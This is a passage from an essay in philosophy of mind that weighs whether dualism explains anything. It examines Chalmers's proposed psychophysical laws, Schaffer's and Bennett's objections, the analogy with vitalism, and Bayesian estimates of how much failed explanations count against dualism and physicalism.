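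Dualists can also claim some credit of this kind. Moreland's example is a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Jeffrey Schwartz and Rebecca Gladding published in 2011. A patient with an overwhelming urge to wash his hands learns to pause, choose to think about something else and make a habit of it over several weeks. Moreland says Schwartz and Gladding based the treatment on the idea of a soul with free will, and that brain scans before and after confirmed their predictions. He takes this to show that substance dualism has some explanatory power. But a physicalist would also expect the treatment to change the brain, because she thinks choosing a thought is itself a brain process, and repeating a brain process can have lasting effects on the brain. So the scans are no better evidence for dualism than the impossible blue is against it.

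Moreland admits there are few such cases. He blames this partly on dualists, who have focused on philosophical arguments, and partly on scientists, who in his view have ruled out dualist theories as unscientific without testing them. If he is right, this shortage is weaker evidence against dualism than it appears.

### Why the brain matters so much

Lycan does allow materialism one explanatory advantage. If the mind is physical, it is no surprise that it depends so heavily on the brain. A dualist who thinks mind and body interact has to explain why a non-physical mind would need such a complicated brain.

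Lycan suggests that a dualist could treat the brain as a transducer, a device that converts signals from one form into another, as a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal. The stimulation of the retina contains far less information than the visual experience it produces, so an enormous amount of processing must happen in between. On this suggestion, that processing is what the brain is for. Lycan asks whether this is plausible and answers, "Of course not." But he thinks it is implausible only because dualism is, and he considers it a pretty good explanation for someone who already believes in dualism and mind-body interaction.

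Lycan answers Churchland's argument from neural dependence in much the same way. Churchland assumed that a non-physical mind would need the brain only for sensations and for carrying out decisions, and Lycan asks which dualist ever said so. Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detail, although Lycan adds in a later paper that Descartes made an exception for free will. Lycan says that most people can't do complicated reasoning without a calculator, and that a non-physical mind might likewise be unable to do it without a brain.

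Moreland argues that a capacity can depend on the brain without belonging to it. If Smith uses a magnet to pick up iron filings he can't reach, studying the magnet won't tell us much about Smith. But without the magnet Smith can still walk, talk and look for a stick. If he could do nothing at all without it, and lost a particular ability whenever a particular part of it broke, we would start to suspect that the magnet was part of Smith.

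These replies show that a substance dualist can accept neural dependence. But evidence that is consistent with a view can still count against it, if a rival view made that evidence more probable. Suppose that before anyone had studied the brain, substance dualists thought it equally likely that the mind needs the brain for none, some or all of its reasoning and feeling, while physicalists expected it to need the brain for all of it. The discovery that it does would then be three times as probable under physicalism as under substance dualism. Someone who had been evenly divided between the views would now give substance dualism a credence of 0.25.

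These numbers are invented, but the discovery counts against substance dualism to some degree as long as substance dualists took the other possibilities seriously. Many surely did, since those who believed that the mind outlives the body thought it could function without a brain at least some of the time. They can say, as Moreland does, that the mind depends on the brain only while it is embodied, but physicalists don't need this extra claim.

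A substance dualist would not avoid the loss by making complete dependence part of her view from the beginning. The discovery would then be just as probable on her view as on physicalism, but her view would be only one of the three kinds of substance dualism, so it would start with a third of substance dualism's credence and end up at 0.25 again.

Property dualists expect the mind to depend on the brain as confidently as physicalists do. Neural dependence is therefore a reason to prefer physicalism to substance dualism, but it gives little reason to prefer physicalism to property dualism, which Lycan describes as the more common view among recent dualists.

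### Whether dualists were trying to explain anything

Moreland's main reply is that most dualists believe in the soul because they think they are directly aware of it, not because of what it explains. Someone looking at a tree doesn't posit the tree to explain her visual experience, and Moreland thinks people can likewise reasonably believe in the soul without treating it as a hypothesis. Lycan, arguing on the dualist's behalf, similarly wrote in 2012 that he knew of no dualist who held the view on explanatory grounds, and that dualists' arguments are generally deductive.

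This is a good reply for experiences, since most physicalists agree that people are directly aware of their pains. But being aware of a pain is different from being aware that it is non-physical. If Place was right, people who describe their pains are describing brain processes without realising it. The reply is weaker still for the soul. Lycan mentions David Hume's view that we are not aware of our selves at all, and adds that we are certainly not aware that they are immaterial.

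So dualists need arguments, such as the knowledge argument and the zombie argument. If one of these is sound, dualism is true, however little it explains. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is no weaker for making no empirical predictions. But the arguments for dualism are much more disputed than Euclid's proof, so someone who is unsure whether the zombie argument works still has to consider the rest of the evidence.

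Moreland also says that dualists who offer the soul as an explanation are usually trying to explain philosophical facts, not neuroscientific findings. His examples include the unity of consciousness, the identity of a person over time and the possibility of surviving without a body. This changes which facts the charge is about but doesn't answer it, since dualists may not explain these facts any better than physicalists do. Bayne made his complaint in a chapter criticizing the arguments from the unity of consciousness. Physicalists can also reject some of the supposed facts, including the possibility of surviving without a body. Moreland acknowledges that some critics say we understand how a soul could cause experiences no better than how a brain could.

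Lycan finds one thing that a soul might explain. If experiences are non-physical properties, it is strange for a purely physical object to have them, and less strange for a non-physical thing to have them. This may give a property dualist a reason to become a substance dualist, but it won't persuade a physicalist, who denies that experiences are non-physical.

Finally, Moreland argues that we should judge dualism by its own standards, and that predicting empirical data isn't an important one. But an astrologer could say the same about astrology. Moreland answers that physicalists can challenge his standards, but that the argument would then be about which theoretical virtues matter most, which is a philosophical question. This is true, but it doesn't show that his ranking is right.

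He supports the ranking with an example from chemistry. Chemists had a rule for where the atoms go when a hydrogen halide reacts with an alkene, and hydrogen bromide seemed to break it. They had such good evidence for the theory behind the rule that they kept it despite the exception, which went unexplained from 1869 until 1933. Moreland thinks dualists can treat their failure to explain empirical data as a similarly minor problem. But he concedes that enough exceptions of different kinds would have forced the chemists to give up their theory, whereas he doesn't think any number of unexplained findings in neuroscience could force dualists to give up theirs.

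A dualist who takes this position concedes that her view doesn't explain the data. She can reasonably deny that this makes it false, because a theory that makes no predictions can't make a wrong one. But she can't cite Schwartz and Gladding's brain scans as evidence for it. This position is also hard for an interactionist to hold, because whether anything non-physical affects the brain is at least partly a physiological question.

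## Whether laws linking mind and brain explain consciousness

Other dualists do want to explain the data. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, proposed treating experience as physicists treat electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electromagnetism with the mechanical processes that earlier theories relied on, so Maxwell and others accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and worked out the laws that connect them to everything else. Physicists explain a great deal with charge without explaining charge itself in terms of anything simpler.

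Chalmers suggests treating experience as a basic feature of the world and adding basic psychophysical laws. He calls this naturalistic dualism, and he expects the new laws to supplement the laws of physics without interfering with them. He admits that such a theory wouldn't explain why there is any experience at all. But physicists can't explain why there is any matter, and nobody counts that against their theories. They explain particular facts about matter by deriving them from basic laws, and Chalmers hopes to do the same for experience.

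### What the laws would have to cover

A law linking brain state N to pain would cover only that state. According to Chalmers, a full set of laws would determine which physical systems have experiences, which of their physical properties matter for experience, and what kind of experience each system has. He offered three principles as a start.

One proposed law linking mind and brain is structural coherence, the principle that the structure of someone's experience matches the structure of the information her brain makes available for speech and for controlling what she does. For example, the colours people experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system sorts light along three axes. Churchland relied on such a match when he predicted the impossible blue. Chalmers thinks researchers might even use the principle to learn something about what it is like to be a bat. But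 almost everyone, including physicalists, takes it for granted.

Another principle, organisational invariance, is that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same experiences, whatever they consist of. Chalmers argues for it by supposing that it is false. Then there could be a brain that experiences red and a silicon duplicate, with a chip for every neuron, that experiences blue. Imagine turning the brain into the duplicate a few neurons at a time. Somewhere along the way there must be two stages that share more than nine-tenths of their parts but differ in experience. Now install both versions of the remaining part in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red to blue and back, but because her causal organisation stays the same, she never notices and never reports a change. Chalmers finds this too implausible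 to accept. (A dualist who thinks that experiences have no physical effects may find it less implausible, since on her view the experience of red was never what made anyone say "red".)

Chalmers doesn't regard either principle as a basic law, because organisation and availability for speech are high-level notions. He suggests that a basic law might concern information. He uses the term in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, in which a thermostat carries information because it can be in different states and the difference affects something else, such as a boiler. Brain states form a much larger space of such differences, and experiences seem to form a matching space. Chalmers proposes that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. This would help to explain his other principles. Experiences would match the information in the brain because they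 are an aspect of it, and what a system is made of wouldn't matter because neurons and chips can carry the same information.

Chalmers's principle that information has an experiential aspect, which he called "more of an idea than a theory", doesn't yet meet his own requirements. If all information has such an aspect, a thermostat has some very simple experience, which he thinks is less implausible than it sounds. If only some information does, the law needs a further condition, which he doesn't supply. The principle also leaves open what kind of experience a system has. Chalmers accepts that it is conceivable for someone's experiences of red and green to be swapped while all the similarities and differences between her colours stay the same, so a law about patterns of difference can't distinguish the two arrangements.

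The comparison with charge is also imperfect, because physicists accepted charge to explain their own measurements. Lycan (2007), in *Recent Naturalistic Dualisms*, points out that they have no such data that call for experience, so they would be adding it to physics only to help philosophers. When Dennett asked for independent evidence of experience, Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that nobody posits experience to explain something else, because it is itself one of the things that need explaining. That is a good reason to count experience among the facts. But the claim that experience is basic is a posit, and so are the laws, which would have to provide any explanation that naturalistic dualists offer.

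### Bennett's argument

Suppose dualists did find laws that met the requirements. Bennett (2021), in *Why I am not a dualist*, argues that this wouldn't make up for what people find missing in physicalism:

1. A dualist with a minimally plausible view should posit only a few basic experiential properties and a few basic laws, and use them to bring order to the great variety of experiences and correlations.
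2. It is odd to expect researchers to discover those few properties and laws while insisting that they could never discover a physical explanation of consciousness.
3. If the laws take one form, they bring us no closer to solving the hard problem. If they take another, they put an equally hard problem in its place.
4. So dualism doesn't help with the explanatory failure that people see in physicalism.

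Chalmers agrees about the small stock. He wrote in 1996 that the basic laws of consciousness, like those of physics, should be simple enough to print on a T-shirt. But it is hard to see how to find laws that simple. Robert Adams, whom Schaffer (2020) quotes in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, doubted that all experiences belong to one natural ordering, in which the taste of anise might come between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide. A dualist can reply that long lists have had short explanations before. Chemists knew of more than sixty elements before anyone discovered that protons, neutrons and electrons make up all of them. This is a reason for patience, but it isn't evidence that a few basic experiences make up all the others.

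A dualist could also reject Bennett's first premise and do without psychophysical laws. David Bourget has sketched a theory on which each physical property, when it first appears in the universe, pairs with an experience at random, and the two stay together from then on. Schaffer asks what keeps them together if no law does. Without an answer, the dualist no longer explains why experiences go with brain states, which is what the laws were meant to explain.

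The best reply to Bennett's second premise is that finding laws is a different kind of task from finding a physical explanation. Chalmers argues that facts about physical structure and dynamics imply only more facts about structure and dynamics, so we could not derive experience from any discovery about the brain. Someone looking for psychophysical laws starts with people's experiences and looks for a pattern, so she doesn't have to derive experience from anything. Similarly, nobody can work out the height of a hill from a map that shows only latitude and longitude, however detailed. But given the map and a few hundred measurements of height, someone might find a simple formula that fits them all.

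This is a good reply if Chalmers is right about what one can derive from physical facts. But Bennett's charge still has some force. The dualist expects researchers to discover that familiar experiences such as pain result from a few basic ones that nobody has identified yet. If that is right, people know less about the nature of their own pains than they thought, and they should be less confident that no physical account could fit them.

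We can easily think of laws with each of the outcomes in Bennett's third premise. If a law links N directly to pain, people will still wonder why N comes with pain and not a tickle. If a law links every electron to a speck of experience, they will wonder how billions of specks add up to the pain of a stubbed toe. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003), Chalmers asks for an account, based on natural principles, of how and why consciousness is related to physical processes. He can say that such an account stops at a basic law. Newton, for example, derived the orbits of the planets from the law that masses attract each other, without explaining why they do.

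This seems fair, but it means dualists can't promise to show why brains come with experience. Anyone who became a dualist hoping for that will be disappointed. People persuaded by the zombie argument still have their reason for being dualists, since that argument never depended on what dualists can explain.

### The physical side of a law

Schaffer's main objection would arise even if dualists needed only one law. He gives basic psychophysical laws the form "anything with physical property P has experience E". (Substance dualists would also have to say what ties each mind to its own body.) He has no complaint about E, since that would beg the question against dualists. He thinks that nothing can take the place of P:

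1. In a basic law, P can't be a higher-level property or a long list of dissimilar alternatives.
2. P must go together with human experiences, because those are the ones whose correlations with the brain need explaining.
3. No physical property meets both conditions.
4. So there are no basic psychophysical laws.

Smart had a similar worry in 1959. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but he thought these would relate simple things such as particles. He couldn't believe in a basic law that involved a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons.

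The obvious candidate for P is a neural state such as N, but N is a pattern of activity in many cells, and physicists don't mention cells in their basic laws. Schaffer asks us to imagine a version of quantum mechanics in which a system's wave function collapses (goes from a mixture of possible states to a definite one) whenever someone's primary visual cortex becomes active. He thinks we could dismiss this theory just because a visual cortex is the wrong kind of thing to include in a basic law.

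A dualist could replace N with a list of all the arrangements of particles that can make it up. No two people in pain have had exactly the same arrangement, so the law would begin "anything with arrangement 1, or arrangement 2, or arrangement 3" and be astronomically long. She could instead split it into a separate law for each arrangement. Each law would be simple enough, but there would be an enormous number of them, and it would be a coincidence that so many unrelated laws all produced pain.

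If P has to be something basic, it could be a property of particles. "Anything with one unit of negative charge is in pain" has the right form for a basic law, but it implies that electrons are in pain and has no consequences for people. To explain human pain, the dualist needs further principles about how small experiences combine into large ones. If these are also basic laws, the same problem arises, because a human experience would correspond to a hugely complicated arrangement of tiny ones. If they are necessary truths, the dualist undermines her own case against physicalism. Philip Goff points out that we can conceive of a creature whose particles all have experiences while the creature itself has none. If the dualist replies that this creature is conceivable but impossible, she can hardly object when physicalists say the same about zombies.

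Chalmers has considered a possibly more promising approach that combines two ideas about information. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that the physical world ultimately consists of bits, the answers to yes-or-no questions. In integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi measures how much consciousness a system has by how far it integrates information, and represents the character of an experience as a shape in an abstract space. Schaffer replies that even if the world consists of bits, such a shape is not a bit. It is a complicated property that very different systems could share, so it has no more place in a basic law than N does.

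Lycan reaches a similar dilemma with a shorter argument. Either the new basic features occur only inside heads or they occur everywhere. He calls the first hypothesis coherent but "loony". If the features occur everywhere, the dualist has become a panpsychist.

Recent dualists have tried to say what P is. Brad Saad, for instance, argues that dualists have reason to think the physical basis of sensory experience extends outside the head. P would then involve a brain and its surroundings, and would be, if anything, further from basic physics than N.

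A dualist's best option is probably to reject Schaffer's first premise. All the evidence for it comes from laws that connect physical things to other physical things. If experience is as unlike everything else as dualists believe, the laws that govern it may be unlike other laws too. This reply isn't absurd, but it removes much of the appeal of comparing experience with charge, since the comparison was meant to show that psychophysical laws would be like the laws physicists already accept. Chalmers doesn't take this option. He agrees that basic laws about complex organisation would be odd, so he looks for something simpler underneath. Schaffer claims only that each escape he can think of makes dualism less plausible, not that he has ruled out every escape. That seems about right, since his argument gives us reason to be less confident in naturalistic dualism but doesn't refute it.

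### Whether physicalists have the same problem

Physicalists don't posit basic psychophysical laws, so N can be arbitrarily complicated. Schaffer defends what he calls ground physicalism, the view that physical facts make it the case that someone is in pain, much as chemical facts about her body make it the case that she is alive. Such connections regularly involve complicated, medium-sized things such as cells and organs.

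He concedes that his own view has trouble producing principles short enough to fit on a T-shirt. He thinks general principles must underlie the connections between brains and experiences. If nobody can reduce these correlations to a compact set, his principles will be as unwieldy as the dualist's laws. He suggests that identity theorists may be better off, because nature could contain many separate identities.

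Chalmers thinks identity theorists have a different problem. Someone who knows what DNA does and understands what a gene is can work out that genes are made of DNA. Nobody can work out that pain is brain state N in this way. The identity theorist therefore has to accept this identity as a brute fact, and Chalmers says that the only other brute connections in nature are basic laws. In his view, she wants to explain everything a basic law would explain without adding a law to her theory.

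In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, Papineau argues that we feel there is a gap only because we can't stop thinking about mind and brain as dualists do. This is a good account of why the puzzlement would persist even if physicalism were true, but like Churchland's remark about snow and *neige*, it isn't a reason to accept the identity.

Critics complain that nobody knows how to specify the dualist's laws. The philosopher Amy Kind, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Kind's Dualism 2.0*, replies more modestly that physicalists haven't given precise physical or functional specifications of conscious states either. She is right that both sides are waiting for the same research, and either could use the results. But only the dualist needs N, or something underlying it, to be suitable for a basic law.

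### Flammability and charge

The same issues came up in the comments on *Exclude the supernatural?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter complained that people argue for immaterial minds by saying how hard it is to see how matter could be conscious, but never ask whether it is any easier to see how something immaterial could be. Another answered that dualists can take consciousness as basic, just as physicalists take matter as basic.

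The critic compared this to explaining fire by "flammability". Before anyone understood burning, someone could have proposed that things have a basic property of flammability, that they burn readily when they have a lot of it, and that burning uses it up. This would have sounded like a theory but explained nothing. The critic thought it was better to leave a fact unexplained than to posit something to explain it, unless we have to posit that thing or can use it to make successful predictions. For example, we have to assume an external world to get started, and physicists can deduce many truths by assuming that electrons exist.

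The defender of dualism replied that physicalists had no solution to the hard problem either, and that both sides were still speculating about what form a theory should take. He or she claimed only that dualism was "not as obviously false as sometimes made out". The critic had never called it obviously false. Both could have been right, since the critic's claim that dualists had explained nothing was compatible with the defender's claim that nobody had refuted them.

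The comparison with flammability is unfair in one respect, because nobody posited pain to explain something else. But dualists do posit basic laws, and the difference between flammability and charge suggests some criteria for judging those laws.

We should be able to identify what a law appeals to without first observing the thing it is meant to explain. Flammability fails this test as an explanation of why straw burns, because the only way to find out that straw is highly flammable is to set fire to it. Psychophysical laws pass, because a neuroscientist can look for brain state N without knowing whether anyone is in pain.

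A good law also covers cases nobody had in mind when framing it, and it could turn out to be wrong about them. "N brings pain" applies to new people but only repeats the correlation that needed explaining. Structural coherence is better, since a dualist can use it to predict the impossible blue, but Chalmers doesn't think it is basic. He thinks his principle about information could be basic, but nobody can use it to make predictions like this until someone works out which information goes with which experience.

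A few laws should account for many separate facts, as Maxwell's equations do for lightning, compasses and radio. Having a separate law for every brain state would just relabel the correlations between brain states and experiences as laws.

Finally, there should be some reason to think that the things already accepted as basic can't explain the new one. Physicists had tried to explain charge mechanically and failed. Dualists say they have a better reason, since the knowledge argument and the zombie argument would, if sound, show that no physical explanation of experience could work. Without those arguments, a dualist can only point out that nobody has yet explained experience in physical terms, which people once said about life too.

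## What a record of failed explanations shows

People who said this about life were often very sure of it, and they were wrong. Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of the nineteenth century, thought that biologists were coming back to a "vital principle" beyond gravitational, chemical and physical forces. Many physicalists expect dualism to go the same way. Their argument is inductive, which means that it reasons from past cases to a new one:

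1. People have proposed non-physical explanations of many things, including life, disease and behaviour.
2. Wherever scientists have settled the matter, a physical explanation has replaced the non-physical one.
3. Consciousness is similar enough to these cases for the pattern to continue.
4. So consciousness probably has a physical explanation, and dualism is probably false.

Disease is perhaps the simplest case. People once blamed epileptic seizures on gods or demons, and neurologists now explain them by abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Explanations of behaviour changed later. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau describes how scientists from Newton's time onwards were willing to accept vital forces and conscious mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. Most scientists ruled out special mental forces only in the mid-twentieth century, when they understood in detail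 how neurons work.

Life is the case that physicalists cite most often, and the one that dualists have examined most closely.

### What the vital force was meant to explain

LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, describes vitalism as a loose family of claims that changed as chemists and biologists learnt more. Around 1800 most scientists thought that only living tissue could produce organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which animals excrete, by heating ammonia with cyanate. But the Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius concluded that urea could not be fully organic. Others worried that Wöhler had got his cyanate from an animal's horn, so a living thing had still contributed. Hermann Kolbe removed that worry in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials.

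Vitalists then made narrower claims. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur could grant that chemists can make urea and still argue that fermentation requires a living organism. He was right that organisms caused the fermentation he studied, but fermentation can also happen without them. The chemist Justus Liebig thought that ordinary chemical forces carried out digestion but that a vital force, which nobody found, had to regulate them.

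The last important dispute was about embryos. Wilhelm Roux proposed that a fertilised egg divides up its hereditary material as it splits, so that each cell receives only what it needs to form its part of the body. He killed one of the two cells of a divided frog egg, and the remaining cell grew into half an embryo, as he expected. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin's egg, and each grew into a whole organism. Driesch concluded that physics and chemistry only partly determine how an organism develops, and that an immaterial factor, which he called an entelechy, determines the rest.

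Chemists and biologists removed most of the need for a vital force, but the history is more complicated than premise 2 suggests. Few biologists accepted Driesch's theory of entelechy, even when they had no good account of development to replace it. Peter and Jean Medawar rejected vitalism, but as late as 1983 they wrote that Driesch's lectures are a reminder of how much about development remains unexplained.

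It is also unclear how many of these explanations were non-physical. Liebig and the anatomist Xavier Bichat thought that vital forces arise from the organisation of matter and are on a par with gravity. If chemists had found such a force, physicists would probably have added it to their list of forces, as they did with electromagnetic forces. Physical explanations are bound to have a perfect record if "physical" means whatever scientists end up needing. The record counts against dualism only if we define "physical" to exclude basic mental properties, and by that definition Liebig's failed theory was a physical one.

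### Whether consciousness is like life

The philosopher John Searle, whom LaPorte quotes, said of the puzzle about consciousness, "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." He thinks that biologists dispelled the mystery of life by learning more about its mechanisms, and that neuroscientists can do the same for consciousness.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls this induction tempting but rejects it. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform certain functions, such as reproducing or adapting to an environment, and their doubts disappeared when biologists found mechanisms that did. But Chalmers already accepts that physical mechanisms can perform every function associated with the mind, such as telling colours apart or reporting what one sees. He asks why anyone who performs these functions also has experiences. Someone who accepts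 an explanation of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but objects that it doesn't explain how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood what a gene is. After hearing how the brain takes in and reports information, though, one can still ask why there is any experience without seeming to misunderstand anything.

LaPorte reaches much the same conclusion by comparing pain with digestion. If the right chemicals met under the right conditions in a stomach and didn't break down the food, our theory of chemistry would have to be wrong. But suppose we found a wounded soldier whose "pain fibres" fired normally and gave him the taste of beer. We would have to revise our beliefs about the link between those fibres and pain, but our account of when neurons fire could stay the same. LaPorte thinks that vitalists and their opponents disagreed about which mechanisms exist, a disagreement that more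 knowledge of mechanisms was certain to help resolve.

He adds that some vitalists did argue from consciousness, which was one of L. R. Wheeler's main arguments for vitalism in 1939. Biologists left this argument to philosophers and never found a mechanism that answered it, so the part of vitalism that most resembles modern dualism isn't among the failures on the list.

A commenter on LessWrong similarly criticized people who cite the successes of reductive explanation (explaining something wholly in terms of simpler physical processes) against dualists. Chalmers already grants that scientists can explain nearly everything except consciousness this way, so the commenter called reminding him of those successes "perfectly valid, but totally redundant".

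This argument is too quick, because even if all the successes are real, they may not make an exception less likely. Suppose that in 1800 a woman gives a credence of 0.3 to life and consciousness both involving something non-physical, 0.1 to only life doing so, 0.1 to only consciousness doing so, and 0.5 to neither doing so. Her credence in dualism about consciousness is therefore 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. If she then learns that life involves nothing non-physical, only the last two possibilities remain, and her credence in dualism falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. But if she had considered the two questions unrelated and given each a 0.4 chance of a non-physical answer, learning about life would have left her credence in dualism at 0.4.

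Dualists sometimes object that the inductive argument begs the question by assuming that consciousness is like everything else. The example suggests that physicalists need only some reason to think that the two questions were likely to have the same kind of answer. Chalmers's reply is a reason to think that they weren't, and it protects dualism to the extent that it is convincing.

### The imaginary vitalist

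In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems. The vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, because he can imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive. Dennett and Chalmers agree that this vitalist is confused. Dennett thinks Chalmers has given no reason to believe his own question is any better, and has only restated the claim that consciousness is special.

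Chalmers replied that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because real vitalists asked a different question. They asked how a merely physical system could do such complicated things, and he doubts that many asked why doing them comes with life. He also offers an explanation of why consciousness should be the only exception. We observe only the structure of things in the world around us and what they do, so we never have grounds for thinking that something else about them needs explaining. Our own experiences are the only case in which we have access to more than that.

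Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, recalls a real vitalist, her school biology teacher, who argued that because he couldn't imagine how to get living things out of dead molecules, neither biology nor chemistry could ever explain it. It isn't clear whether his example helps Chalmers or Dennett. He was the kind of vitalist Chalmers describes if he couldn't see how molecules could grow and reproduce, but the kind Dennett describes if he could have followed a complete account of growth and reproduction and still felt that life itself was missing. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, partly sides with Dennett, arguing that the analogy with vitalism has merit and that we should be sceptical of Chalmers's argument.

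But even if all vitalists had been like the ones Dennett describes, that would show only that a confused question can feel deep. To show that Chalmers's question is confused, Dennett needs to argue that nothing is left to explain once we have explained what consciousness does. He lists what impresses him about his own mind, including his delight in some things, his sinking feelings of foreboding and his inability to keep more than a few items in mind at once. He considers all of these to be functions, and says nothing is left to wonder about if you subtract them. Chalmers doubts that a feeling of foreboding is only a function. He also borrows a comparison from Gregg Rosenberg: taking away a colour's hue may leave nothing noticeable, but a colour also has brightness and saturation, so it isn't just a hue.

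The history of vitalism can't settle the dispute, because each side describes that history according to what it already thinks about experience. It should still make dualists a little less confident. Most people who find it obvious that no physical account could explain experience are relying partly on what they can imagine, and the examples of Kelvin and the biology teacher show that this is an unreliable guide.

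Churchland gives more examples of the same kind. Astronomers once thought a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was a trivial problem, but explaining it required Einstein's theory of general relativity. They also thought it would be very hard to find out what stars consist of, since nobody could fetch a sample, but they were able to work it out by passing starlight through a prism. Before 1953 many biologists expected to learn how proteins fold before they learnt how parents pass on traits, but they understood inheritance first. She concludes that when scientists know little about a subject, nobody can tell which problems will turn out to be hard.

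This should make physicalists cautious too. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit looked like a routine problem for existing physics, but existing physics couldn't explain it. Churchland also points out that neuroscientists hadn't solved the supposedly easy problems either. For instance, a person's signature looks much the same whether she writes it with her hand, her foot or a pen in her mouth, and nobody could say how the brain represents it. The younger and less successful neuroscience is, the less past success physicalists have to extrapolate from.

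Churchland accuses philosophers who think consciousness is beyond science of arguing from ignorance, by claiming to know that we will never understand it because we don't understand it now. Colin McGinn, who thinks the problem may be too hard for human minds, replied in The New York Review of Books that her charge was garbled. Whether a lack of results is evidence depends on how likely the search was to produce some, as with the FBI's search for evidence against Bob. This applies to dualists' failures too.

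### What twenty failures are worth

Suppose that, if dualism is true, each attempt to produce a dualist explanation of consciousness has a chance *s* of succeeding, and that no attempt can succeed if dualism is false. Someone starts with a credence *p* in dualism and then sees *n* attempts fail. If dualism is true, the probability of all those failures is (1−s)^n, and if it is false, the probability is 1. By Bayes's theorem, her new credence is

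p(1−s)^n / [p(1−s)^n + 1 − p].

If she starts at 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt if dualism is true | Credence after 20 failures | Credence after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.296 | 0.28 |

If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, twenty failures substantially lower her credence in dualism. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they barely change it, and it would take over 1,000 failures to lower it to 0.13. The argument that dualists have tried for centuries and got nowhere is therefore incomplete unless we also know how often they would have succeeded if they had been right.

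The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty theories that all make the same mistake provide little more evidence than one, and a single failure when *s* is 0.05 only lowers her probability from 0.3 to 0.29. The calculation also assumes that *s* stays the same, although later attempts may do better because researchers have learnt from earlier ones or have better instruments.

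Another assumption is that a false view never appears to succeed. If a dualist attempt had a 2 per cent chance of seeming to succeed even though dualism was false, each failure would count slightly less against dualism, and twenty of them would leave her at 0.19 instead of 0.13. Finally, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt. A vague suggestion that the soul does the thinking isn't much of one, and a failed theory of fermentation wasn't an attempt to explain consciousness. The fermentation theory's failure can lower her credence in dualism only indirectly, as described earlier, by making her expect a similar answer about consciousness.

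The value of *s* would have been high for Driesch's theory, since an entelechy that steers embryos should make a difference that biologists can detect. Naturalistic dualists have reason to expect a low value. Chalmers says that researchers can't directly observe other people's experiences in an experiment and have to rely on reports and on their own case, so any theory of consciousness will remain more speculative than other scientific theories. If he is right, the failure to find psychophysical laws so far is weak evidence that there are none, but he would have to accept that the next attempt is likely to fail too.

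Moreland claims that few people have seriously tried to test dualist theories. If that is true, *n* is small, which would also help dualists here. But a dualist who relies on this claim can't also present her view as the product of a long and thorough investigation.

### The failures of physicalists

Physicalists have also tried and failed to close the explanatory gap. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness depends on groups of neurons that fire in step, 35 to 75 times a second, which might be how the brain combines the colour and shape of an object. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the contents of consciousness are in a "global workspace", which makes information available to many specialised processes in the brain. Roger Penrose appealed to processes that no algorithm could carry out, and others appealed to chaos or quantum mechanics. *Facing Up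 to the Problem of Consciousness* objects that each of these proposals might be right about what the brain does, but we could still ask why a brain that does it has experiences.

We can apply the same test to these failures. Let *r* be the chance that a physicalist attempt closes the gap if physicalism is true, and let *m* be the number of attempts that have failed. If dualism and physicalism are the only options, the two sets of failures together multiply the odds of dualism by

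(1−s)^n / (1−r)^m.

When both sides have failed equally often and had the same chance of success, the likelihood ratio is 1. If dualism and physicalism are the only options, someone who began with a credence of 0.3 in dualism still has a credence of 0.3. If there is a third view, the failures can lower the probability of both. Suppose she gives 0.3 to dualism, 0.6 to physicalism and 0.1 to another view, and dualism and physicalism each fail twenty times, with a 0.05 chance of success each time. If those failures don't count against the third view, its probability rises to 0.24, while physicalism remains twice as probable as dualism.

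A physicalist who wants to use this record against dualism has to find some difference between the two sides. Pointing to effort would weaken her case, because far more people, with far more money, have looked for physical explanations of the mind than for psychophysical laws. Say each side's attempts have a 0.05 chance of success if its view is true. If physicalists have then failed forty times and dualists twenty, a credence of 0.3 in dualism should rise to 0.54.

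She can answer that most neuroscientists weren't trying to close the gap. Koch said in a 1992 interview that it was better to forget about subjective feelings for the time being, since they might not have a scientific solution, and to study things like visual awareness. This is a fair answer, and it removes most of those forty failures. But it also means she can't describe neuroscience as a long effort to solve the hard problem that is slowly succeeding. Dualists can also excuse their lack of results by saying they haven't tried much, but that is no reason to believe dualism.

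A more promising difference is in how much success to expect. Papineau thinks we feel the gap only because we can't stop thinking as dualists. If he's right, *r* is close to zero, and failing to remove the feeling doesn't count against physicalism. He also denies that identifying one thing with another usually requires the kind of explanation that dualists ask for. Nineteenth-century chemists identified common salt with sodium chloride because they always found the two together and the two shared some causes and effects. Nobody complained of a gap, though the chemists couldn't derive salt's whiteness or its crystals from the physics of sodium chloride.

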